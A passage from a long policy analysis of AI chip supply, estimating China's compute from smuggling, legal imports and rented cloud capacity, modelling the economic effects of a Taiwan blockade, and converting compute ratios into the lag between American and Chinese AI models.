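The two studies are compatible. If the 140,000 chips that arrived in 2024 were mostly H100s, about 520,000 H100-equivalents would have had to arrive in other years, presumably mostly in 2025. Because Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s, far fewer than 520,000 chips would have been enough.

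### Nvidia's objection and the replies

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion to China, pointing to the size of Nvidia's newest systems, which weigh nearly two tons each. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) contrasts that claim with the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. American officials have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to ChinaTalk. The company is also suspected of smuggling chips into China, but this has not been proven.

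Huang's argument about weight doesn't apply to most of the reported cases, which involve H100 cards and servers far smaller than the two-ton systems. Nvidia also can't easily know where its chips end up, because it sells many of them through server makers and distributors, who sell to a large network of resellers. Grunewald and Fist argue that American law gives companies little reason to look further, because prosecutors must show that an exporter broke the rules wilfully.

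In 2025 BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, so the government had few people to look for smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist note that researchers could identify American chips in Russian weapons because soldiers in Ukraine collected the weapons, but nobody collects Chinese servers that way. They conclude that the lack of detailed data doesn't rule out large-scale smuggling.

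That reply is sound, but it can't establish a particular number. Researchers who use only explicit records find much less. C4ADS, a nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, found $13.4 million of high-end Nvidia chips moving through third countries in trade records from 2022 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. At $30,000 each, that would be about 450 chips. C4ADS says the actual amount could be far higher because it counted only chips named in the records.

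Both sides also have an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia wants to sell more chips abroad and Grunewald works at a policy institute that favours stronger enforcement. The claim that there is no evidence of smuggling is no longer reasonable after arrests in Singapore and a 2026 American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. But nobody outside government appears to have a reliable total for smuggled chips.

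Finished AI models offer another kind of evidence. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese labs carry signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese firms can't legally buy those chips, so the labs must have rented or smuggled them. The analysis can't show how many chips the labs used, or whether they were rented or smuggled.

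### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could apparently rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The agency now says its 2023 rule already covered such rentals, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Cloud companies did not publish how much they rented to Chinese customers.

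One way to limit estimates of how many chips China rents is to start from all the chips that foreign cloud companies own. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, used Epoch AI data showing that American cloud providers held about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022. After allowing for what American AI labs rent, it put the upper bound for Chinese companies at about 9 million and the lower bound at 670,000. The upper bound is how much Chinese customers could have rented, and there is no sign that they rented anything close to it.

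Another method is to track individual data centres and infer who uses them. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three Johor sites hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants. This method gives a much firmer number than the global subtraction, but it misses tenants who rent small amounts in many places, and it depends on identifying the tenants correctly.

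Whether a chip is counted may also depend on what it is used for. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this company to be ByteDance. Some of the chips at those sites may be used to recommend videos rather than to train language models. The new American rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, so a regulator might leave out chips that an analyst includes in China's total.

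### The Institute for Progress totals

IFP's autumn 2026 estimate combines Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. It puts China's access at 4.6 million H100-equivalents now and 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site relaying a South China Morning Post report. Within those totals, rented foreign compute rises from 1 million to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews gives no error ranges and does not say how IFP treats retired chips.

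Smuggled chips make up about a fifth of the current supply, or some 920,000 chips, according to the Hindustan Times. That leaves about 2.7 million from domestic production and legal imports. ChinaTalk's estimates from the same year indicate how far reasonable analysts differ.

| Estimate | Total, H100-equivalents | Rented abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026, from chip supply | 2.7 million | More than a third |
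| ChinaTalk, April 2026, from workloads | 2.8 million | Not separated |
| IFP, autumn 2026 | 4.6 million | 1 million |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 6 million (implied) | About 1.2 million |
| IFP, forecast for 2027 | 8.8 million | 2.8 million |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached the first figure by adding up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and cloud access. A day later, ChinaTalk published a colleague's estimate of how much compute China's AI workloads would need. The colleague already knew the first figure and admitted to a good deal of guesswork, so the close match is weak confirmation. The workload estimate also depends on how close to peak speed the chips are assumed to run. An analyst who gets 2.8 million by assuming 30% of peak speed would get 2.1 million by assuming 40%.

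By November ChinaTalk had built a new model and lowered its estimate of the rented share from more than a third to about a fifth. It estimated a higher share, one third, for clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which it defines as the supply that companies can use to train the most advanced models. The share is higher because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

IFP's figures imply that the number of smuggled chips would fall from about 920,000 now (a fifth of 4.6 million) to 620,000 at the end of 2027 (7% of 8.8 million, according to an earlier press account). For that to happen, Chinese owners would have to retire smuggled chips much faster than new ones arrived. More likely, the two percentages come from different versions of the estimate or measure different things.

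ServerNews also reports that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI training as China. Sixteen times China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents would be about 74 million, several times the 20 million sold worldwide by the spring of 2026, so the ratio must compare something narrower than total computing power.

IFP forecast that American-designed chips would provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027, or 5.7 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting 2.8 million rented and 620,000 smuggled leaves about 2.3 million imported legally. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained no more than 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production combined by the end of 2025. IFP therefore seems to have expected China to legally import more than a million additional H100-equivalents within two years, or roughly a million H200s. Nvidia has since stopped those shipments.

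The rented part of the forecast also looks doubtful. When IFP published the estimate, it was still urging Washington to restrict foreign cloud access, and BIS has since done so. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, data centres that already provide more than the permitted amount need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops will have delayed China's supply for advanced training by a little over a month. Uncertainty about how much the rule will stop accounts for about half of the spread in ChinaTalk's results.

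Chinese official figures are of limited help. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) cites an official of a Chinese industry research centre as saying that China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September 2026. That equals about 2.6 million H100-equivalents at the H100's 16-bit speed, or about 1.3 million at its 8-bit speed. The first number is close to the 2.7 million that IFP's figures leave for domestic chips and legal imports. But the article doesn't give the number format, and an official count might include some smuggled chips and leave out idle legal ones.

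### Which uncertainty matters most

In a rough calculation with IFP's current figures, one poorly known quantity can dominate the total. The ranges below assume that the figures for domestic production and legal imports could be off by about 20%. Smuggling has the same proportional range as in Epoch AI's estimate, and the bounds for rented compute come from the May post.

| Source of compute | Low | Middle | High |
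| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic chips and legal imports | 2.2 million | 2.7 million | 3.2 million |
| Smuggled chips | 400,000 | 920,000 | 2.2 million |
| Rented abroad | 670,000 | 1 million | 9 million |

Independent errors partly cancel out, so analysts combine them by squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root. On the high side, the errors are 0.5 million, 1.3 million and 8 million:

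- √(0.5² + 1.3² + 8²) ≈ 8.1 million

Rented compute would produce nearly all of that error. The error would fall to about 1.4 million if analysts knew the rented amount exactly, but would still be 8 million if they knew everything else.

Nine million is an upper limit, however. An analyst who trusts the tracking of individual data centres might set the high estimate for rented compute at 2 million. The combined error would then be about 1.7 million, with smuggling contributing the most. Halving the error in the estimates of domestic production and legal imports would hardly change the combined error.

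Errors in the estimates of smuggled and rented chips can partly cancel out. Megaspeed's servers, for example, count towards China's compute whether they serve Chinese customers from Southeast Asia or have moved to China, so an analyst can be wrong about their location and still get the total right.

### Location checks and customer records

A location check would show whether an exported chip was still in a permitted country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which includes proof of the chip's identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take 4 milliseconds there and back, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in mainland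 China. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location, because a busy network can also cause delay.

Checking the location of even a modest sample of chips would improve on the present estimates. Suppose the United States had exported a million chips to Southeast Asia and checked 1,000 of them at random. If 50 could not be confirmed to be in the region, the estimate for all the exports would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7% to 6.3%, or 37,000 to 63,000 chips. Some of the 50 might be broken or in storage, so the result would be an upper estimate of diversion through that region. The range would still be far narrower than CNAS's for 2024. CNAS proposed that BIS make periodic proof of location a condition of importing chips.

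The method covers only chips that are installed and connected, and it can't find those that smugglers moved before the checks began. Inspectors can visit data centres instead, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective, but the visits are expensive. The prosecutors in the Super Micro case also allege that the defendants deceived inspectors.

Location checks would not help count rented compute, because a chip in Johor can serve a customer in Beijing without moving. To count it, cloud companies need to know who their customers are and who owns them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers are expected under the November rule to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers, and a data centre's refusal to answer is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve. BIS could also get its first systematic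 view of the larger rentals from licence applications.

That view would have gaps, because the rule requires no licence for rentals below its threshold and doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States. Avellar and Grunewald also discuss auditing how much capacity a provider allocates to each customer. Such audits would measure rented compute directly, but nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

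Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The two figures would be more useful together. At full load, servers containing 50,000 H200s draw about 62 megawatts, before cooling. If a site had imported that many chips but never used more than 25 megawatts, its operator would have to explain whether the rest were idle or somewhere else.

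## How do governments assess the loss of their own chip supply?

Analysts assessing how much of their own country's chip supply could be lost usually start with a chokepoint analysis. They map the suppliers, measure how concentrated they are, and estimate how long it would take to replace a lost supplier and what the shortage would cost in the meantime.

### Chokepoint analysis

Trade statistics help governments map their chip supply, but they record where a shipment came from, which is often not where the chips were made. In UN data in the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), Hong Kong was the largest chip exporter of 2023, with 20% of the world total, ahead of Taiwan with 18%. Hong Kong makes very few chips and mostly re-exports those made elsewhere. Similarly, a server assembled in Mexico with eight H200 chips enters the United States as a computer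 from Mexico, although TSMC made its most valuable parts.

Governments that map only their supply of AI processors can miss other weak points. Brackett argues that policymakers have largely overlooked field-programmable gate arrays, chips that buyers can reconfigure after manufacture. Defence systems rely on these chips, which are made on older types of production line that China has built in large numbers.

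To measure concentration, analysts often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. SK Hynix held just over 56% of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in early 2026, according to The Korea Times' *What U.S.' tariff push means for Korea's semiconductor industry* (2026). If Samsung and Micron split the rest evenly, the index would be:

- 56² + 22² + 22² ≈ 4,100

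A market with a single supplier scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The index can be calculated by company or by country. TSMC's Arizona plants reduce concentration only when it is calculated by country, but they would keep running if China blockaded Taiwan.

Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chip capacity differ widely. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives 92% of world capacity for the most complex logic chips (ITIF, 2025), while Bloomberg Economics (2026) uses 62%, based on capacity in 2024. The figures probably differ partly because the 92% is older, having appeared in the Taipei Times (2021), and partly because the sources define "advanced" differently. During a blockade of Taiwan, other countries could supply 8% of the world's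 advanced chips if the first figure is right, or 38% if the second is.

Replacing a supplier takes years. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) estimates that building a new chip factory takes two to four years, and sometimes longer. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that buyers who switch to a different chip must also change their software and have it certified again. If a new source takes 36 months to build and a company's stock lasts two months, the company faces a 34-month gap in supply. Doubling the stock would shorten the gap by two months, while halving the construction time would shorten it by 18.

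A chip shortage can cost many times the value of the missing chips. The Taipei Times cited an estimate by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, that losing Taiwan's chips for a year would cost Taiwanese companies $42 billion in revenue and electronics makers up to $500 billion. Electronics makers would therefore lose up to about $12 for every dollar of missing chips. The ratio is high because the lack of a cheap chip can stop production of an expensive product. AI servers are different because chips make up most of their price. An AI company's larger loss would come from the models it couldn't train and the customers it couldn't serve, which is much harder to estimate in dollars.

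### The trade commission's model

The US International Trade Commission is a federal agency that studies the effects of imports. In a November 2023 working paper, its economist Lin Jones and her colleagues estimated how a major disruption of chip trade with Taiwan would affect American buyers. ITIF reports that Taiwan makes 44.2% of the logic chips the United States imports, and that losing them would raise the price American producers pay for logic chips by an estimated 59%. Domestic output would rise by 5% at most, because existing factories have little spare capacity.

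A 59% price rise could accompany a large or a moderate shortage, depending on how easily buyers can do without chips. If every 1% rise in price cut purchases by about 1%, Americans would buy 37% fewer logic chips. If buyers were half as responsive, they would buy 21% fewer.

The 59% is also an average across many kinds of logic chips. A washing machine maker might find another supplier by paying more, but Nvidia designed the H200 for TSMC's manufacturing process and would have to redesign it before Samsung or Intel could make it.

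### Models of a blockade and a war

Bloomberg Economics modelled how a year-long blockade of Taiwan would affect whole economies, assuming it would cut off all of the island's chips. It also assumed that chip-using industries would lose output in proportion to the chips they lost. It called this the "golden screw" assumption, after a part so critical that production stops without it. It then added the effects of trade barriers and a fall in financial markets.

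| | Blockade | War between the US and China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in output of advanced electronics | 60% | 75% outside China |
| Fall in output of other chip-using industries | 30% | 65% outside China |
| US–China trade | 50% tariffs on both sides | Stops completely |
| World GDP, first year | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| Chinese GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
| US GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| Taiwanese GDP | −12.5% | −40% (assumed) |

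Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of the world's output, which happens to match the blockade's estimated effect on world GDP. If their output fell by 30% to 60%, the direct loss would be 1.6% to 3.2% of world GDP. The rest of the blockade's effect must come from other industries, trade and markets, where the modeller has more freedom to choose assumptions.

The golden screw assumption could make the estimate too high or too low. Companies short of chips would put the ones they had into their most profitable products, so their income would fall by a smaller percentage than their chip supply. But if many products needed a chip that only Taiwan makes, a 60% shortage could stop nearly all production. Bloomberg Economics estimates that world GDP would fall by more than 15% in a war if every industry that depends on chips shut down.

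Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, estimates that a blockade of Taiwan would cost 2.8% of world output in the first year, about half of Bloomberg Economics' figure. It expects China's economy to shrink by about 7% and Taiwan's by nearly 40%. Bloomberg Economics expects Taiwan's economy to shrink by only 12.5%, which looks low for an island that imports almost all of its energy and would spend a year under a full blockade.

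A full year is a simplifying assumption. Bloomberg Economics thinks a real blockade would end much sooner, and it considers both a blockade and a war unlikely. But it expects companies to run out of chips within weeks, and idled Taiwanese factories might need months to resume exports. Buyers could therefore lose considerably more than three months of chip supply in a three-month blockade.

### Installed chips and new deliveries

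To assess how a blockade of Taiwan would change the balance of computing power, which GDP models don't show, analysts need to separate the chips already in data centres from the new ones supplied each year. A blockade would stop much of the new supply, but American companies could still use every chip they had already installed.

Imagine that one side has 100 units of computing power and adds 130 a year, while its rival adds 15 and goes from 15 to 30. The first side starts with a lead of 6.7 to 1. After a year, the lead would be:

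- If both sides receive new chips: 230 ÷ 30 ≈ 7.7 to 1
- If only the rival does: 100 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 to 1

The first side's lead would be less than half what it would otherwise have been, even though nobody had destroyed any chips. If deliveries then resumed at the old rate, the lead after the second year would be 230 ÷ 45, or 5.1 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 without the interruption.

The effect is large because the first side adds more in a year than it already owns. If it added only 30 units a year, its lead would be 4.3 to 1 with deliveries and 3.3 to 1 without. The AI industry is closer to the first case. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at about 23 million H100-equivalents, more than the 20 million that all companies sold worldwide between 2022 and the spring of 2026.

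The example also assumes that the rival loses nothing. Chinese AI companies might lose the chips they rent abroad, and Chinese foundries might run short of foreign materials. If the rival received only half of its new chips, the lead would be 100 ÷ 22.5, or 4.4 to 1. An analyst assessing how a blockade would affect the AI race therefore needs to estimate China's losses as carefully as America's.

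### The Section 232 investigation

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security, after an investigation by the Commerce Department. The department opened one on semiconductors in April 2025 and sent its report to President Trump that December. He summarised the findings in a proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

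The department found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025) put the American share of world chip manufacturing at 10% in 2022. If both figures used the same units, American factories would make enough for 40% of the country's needs. The department's figure is probably much lower because it leaves out chips that are made in American plants but packaged abroad. By either measure, the extra 5% of output in the USITC study would meet little of the remaining demand. If domestic supply covers 10% of demand, the extra output would cover another 0.5%.

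The proclamation describes the dependence and its extent, which is the first half of a chokepoint analysis. It doesn't estimate how long it would take to replace Taiwan as a supplier or how much a disruption would cost. The law doesn't require either estimate before the president can act.

Trump agreed that the imports threatened national security and imposed a 25% tariff from 15 January 2026. The tariff covers a narrow group of advanced chips, including the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X, Supply Chain Dive reported. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs, consumer and industrial products, and government use. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips that pass through the country, such as H200s bound for China, and can do little to reduce American dependence on Taiwan.

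The department also recommended a second phase with broader tariffs at a "significant" rate and relief for companies that invest in American production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has since warned Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers that they could face tariffs of up to 100% unless they invest, according to The Korea Times. In September he said a broad tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). Officials were also considering tariffs on laptops, servers and other products that contain chips, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (2026).

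The administration does not appear to have imposed that second phase yet. In November, in a separate trade case, it proposed tariffs on 14 economies but exempted chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment, though technology from China would face an extra tariff of up to 10%, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*. Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) notes that the exempt products from Taiwan and South Korea are crucial to building AI data centres. A final decision is due by 11 March 2027.

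These exemptions reflect how hard it is to reduce this kind of dependence with tariffs. A tariff encourages companies to build American factories that will open in several years, but it raises the price of foreign chips immediately. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) warns that higher costs could push American industries towards older chips and hold back the technologies that national security depends on.

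### Minerals from China

The United States also depends on China for several minerals, including gallium, germanium and the rare earths. AI processors are made mostly of silicon, so they depend on these minerals only indirectly. Data centres use gallium compounds in some power converters and in lasers for optical links, and germanium in optical fibre. Chipmakers use rare earths to polish wafers and to coat the inside of etching machines, whose motors contain rare-earth magnets.

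China has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned sales of both metals to the United States. It suspended the ban until 27 November 2026 and later extended the suspension to late January 2027, according to The Straits Times. During the suspension, exporters still need a licence and may not sell to American military users.

China added export licence requirements for seven rare earths in April 2025, in response to American tariffs. That October it announced much wider rules. These would have covered some goods made outside China with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and required case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips. In November 2025 China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April ones. The wider controls, like the gallium ban, therefore depend on whether China and the United States keep renewing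 their truce.

A stockpile offers more protection against a mineral ban than against a loss of chips. The United States uses roughly 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year. Even at an assumed price of $2,000 a kilogram, two years' supply would cost about $80 million, and the metal would not become obsolete in storage. But an American stockpile would not help a company whose Japanese supplier had run out of gallium, so an assessment of suppliers has to include the countries where manufacturers turn the metal into parts.

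The US government has treated minerals as a related problem. Trump signed a proclamation on processed critical minerals on the same day as the one on chips, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) told importers to expect a preference for processing in the United States or allied countries. Bloomberg Economics left minerals out of its war model, although it thinks China would probably ban their export immediately. Its estimate of a 6.6% fall in American GDP may therefore be too low.

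### American AI companies are already short of chips

A disruption does more damage when buyers have no spare supply, and in 2026 American AI companies had none. CNAS found that chips had replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new AI computing power. TSMC's chief executive said in late 2025 that demand for its advanced chips was about three times what it could make. Its 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at 100% or more by the end of the year, partly because the company postponed maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028.

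Much of CNAS's evidence comes from executives, who may have reasons to exaggerate. Chipmakers benefit when customers believe that chips are scarce, and AI companies can blame suppliers for their own delays. Some of the apparent demand may not be real. During the shortage after the pandemic, buyers placed the same order with several suppliers and later cancelled. TSMC's chief executive has also said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand will last.

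Prices are better evidence. By the spring of 2026, an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, even though rents normally fall as chips age and much faster chips were available. Prices for some types of ordinary computer memory rose by over 600% in 2025.

The memory shortage may outlast the shortage of processors. TSMC expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027, while the chief executive of SK Hynix has said memory could remain short until 2030. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so a manufacturer that switches to HBM for AI chips makes much less memory for phones and laptops. Memory companies also cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and new factories take years to build.

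Electricity could again become the tightest limit on computing power if chip supply improves. A company that expects to lack power will also order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* lists power and water among the supply risks for Taiwan's chipmakers. A blockade that stopped fuel shipments could shut TSMC's factories even if China let finished chips leave.

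CNAS concludes from the shortage that every chip sold to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. Nvidia did move manufacturing capacity from the H200 to newer chips in March 2026, when sales to China had stalled. The size of the effect is less certain. The 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported in Hong Kong would equal about 2.6% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. They would have used a larger share of Nvidia's wafers and memory, because the H200 is an older design that gets less computing power from each.

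### Does Taiwan's chip industry deter an attack?

Some writers call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield" against a Chinese attack. They argue that China holds back either because a war would wreck its own economy or because it expects the United States to defend Taiwan to protect its own supply of chips.

The economic models offer some support for the Chinese side of the argument. In the blockade scenario, China loses 8.9% of its GDP, nearly three times the American share. In an earlier study, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war would cost $10 trillion and suggested that this gives Taipei, Beijing and Washington a strong incentive to avoid one.

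In *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, argues that dependence on Taiwan for chips could give China an asymmetric advantage. If Washington helped Taiwan resist, the fighting could cause long economic turbulence that American voters would not tolerate, so China might expect the United States to give way. RAND sees generally no good responses once a crisis has begun, because too few chip factories exist elsewhere.

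The disagreement depends partly on what Chinese leaders want. A blockade would cost China more than it would cost the United States, so it looks like a bad choice if they care mainly about economic growth. It looks better if they care mainly about the balance of power in AI, because it could halve America's lead without China capturing any factories. American export controls strengthen this second motive, because China can't legally buy TSMC's best AI chips and so would lose fewer of them in a blockade than American companies would.

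Chips may also matter less than both sides of the debate suppose. According to Bloomberg Economics, the most likely trigger for an invasion is a belief in Beijing that Taiwan is about to separate permanently from China. A government that felt it had to act for that reason might accept an 11% fall in GDP, and it probably would not attack for chips alone.

### Factories in the United States

TSMC's first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips. CNAS lists five more factories in a planned investment of $165 billion, and The Korea Times now puts the company's American commitment at about $250 billion. Tariffs may have contributed less to this expansion than the administration suggests. *Semiconductor tariffs as policy whiplash* questions whether the threat of a 100% tariff compelled Taiwanese companies to expand in the United States, and TSMC had already announced its first Arizona plant in 2020.

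American factories would soften the loss of Taiwan. If they could supply a fifth of the first side's new chips in the earlier example, that side would add 26 units during the blockade, and its lead would be 126 ÷ 30, or 4.2 to 1, instead of 3.3 to 1. If they could supply half, the lead would be 5.5 to 1. Those gains require packaging and memory as well as processors. A wafer from Arizona that had to be packaged in Taiwan would be no use in a blockade. TSMC plans two packaging plants in the United States, but the country would still need foreign memory, materials and lithography machines.

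The Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, describes more American production as an insurance policy against a blockade or attack. How much to pay for it depends on the risk. In *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, Miao (2024) used an economic model of competition between foundries and found that the best subsidy is low when a disruption is unlikely. A much simpler calculation starts with a 3.2% fall in American GDP, or about $1 trillion. If domestic factories prevented a fifth of that loss, they would save $200 billion in a blockade. That protection would be worth $2 billion a year if the annual chance of a blockade were 1%, and $10 billion a year if it were 5%.

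Making more chips at home could strengthen or weaken deterrence. An American president could support Taiwan with less harm to the US economy, which would weaken China's ability to threaten. But the United States would also have less self-interest in defending Taiwan, and Chinese leaders might notice that. For now the change is limited because new plants take years to build. TSMC's finance chief said in July that a shortage of construction workers and limited infrastructure were holding back the Arizona expansion, according to a Reuters report in Global Times. Customers have already booked all the output of TSMC's planned fourth Arizona factory, although construction has not begun. In a blockade, the US government would have to decide whether to let those customers keep their chips or divert some to the armed forces and other buyers.

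## Does having more chips mean having better AI?

A government that keeps its chip supply through a crisis still has to put the chips to good use. When analysts infer a country's strength in AI from its hardware, they assume that its companies can run the chips well, that more computing leads to better models, and that businesses or armed forces use those models. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and the resulting errors don't always favour the same country.

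### From chips to usable compute

Suppose American laboratories have 16 times as many H100-equivalents as Chinese ones. If better software and networking let the Americans get 40% of their chips' peak speed while the Chinese get 30%, the Americans do about 21 times as much useful computing. But both sides also need chips to serve customers. If the Americans use a quarter of their computing to develop models and the Chinese use half, the ratio for development falls to about 11 to 1. These percentages are invented because companies rarely publish the real ones.

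American companies have more customers. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Those customers also help pay for new chips, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

A chip shortage can worsen service for customers even when a company's models do well in tests. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 went straight to the top of global rankings in July 2025, but ran so slowly that the company joked about it within days. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. Both companies let anyone download their models, so foreign firms with more chips can run them for users the developers can't serve.

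Training has also become more like serving users. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the developer trains it on the attempts that worked, so chips spend much of the time generating answers, as they do for customers. American firms now spend more than half of their computing power on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A chip that is good at serving users can therefore contribute more to training than before.

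The largest training runs still need many well-connected chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. The site has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing, but only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### How long should China's lag be?

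A simple formula turns a compute ratio into a time lag. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the amount behind each side's best model grows by a factor of g every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when g multiplied by itself t times equals R. Solving for t gives:

- lag in years = log R ÷ log g

Assume that the compute used to train leading models grows five times a year, which is roughly the past rate. For a 16-fold gap:

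- log 16 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.72 years, or about 21 months

Algorithmic efficiency shortens the wait. If it improves threefold a year, close to Egan's estimate, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year:

- log 16 ÷ log 15 ≈ 1.02 years, or about 12 months

This second answer assumes that both sides get the new methods at the same time. A method that the leader keeps secret widens the gap in effective compute. If it doubled the leader's efficiency, the ratio would become 32 to 1 and the lag would grow to about 15 months.

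Doubling the ratio adds only three months to the expected lag, so even a large error in a chip count has a limited effect. The growth rate matters as much. Companies can't raise training compute fivefold every year for long if their stock of chips only doubles each year. If compute doubled and efficiency tripled each year, effective compute would grow sixfold a year, and the same 16-fold gap would mean a lag of about 19 months.

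A similar calculation by IFP in 2026 found that American laboratories' 16-fold computing advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* That corresponds to effective compute growing about 13-fold a year. ChinaTalk says the 16-fold figure compares the top laboratories in each country and includes chips that the Chinese laboratories rent abroad, while ServerNews gave it as a national ratio.

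The observed lag is only about half as long. 80,000 Hours puts it at 6.5 months across dozens of tests. IFP estimated that distillation saves Chinese laboratories about the same amount of time, so press accounts give 6.5 months as both the lag and the time saved. By the formula, halving the lag is equivalent to reducing the compute ratio from 16 to 4.

Distillation may not explain the whole difference. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in a leader's slipstream. The laboratories can copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data months later at a much lower price. Spies may also steal secrets, and a count of chips would not measure any of these advantages.

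Part of the difference may also come from how analysts measure the lag. American companies often hold their best models for months before release, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the public gap. IFP wrote in August 2026 that Chinese models and open-weight models (those anyone can download) lag the frontier by around eight months. Adding two months would bring that lag to 10 months, three short of the expected 13. The ratio may also have been lower when Chinese companies trained the models now in use. At 8 to 1, IFP's growth rate would imply a lag of just under 10 months.

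### How governments measure the lag

Governments can test AI models directly instead of assessing hardware. In April, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

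CAISI combined the results using a method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, chosen so that the gaps between them best account for which tasks each model solved. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

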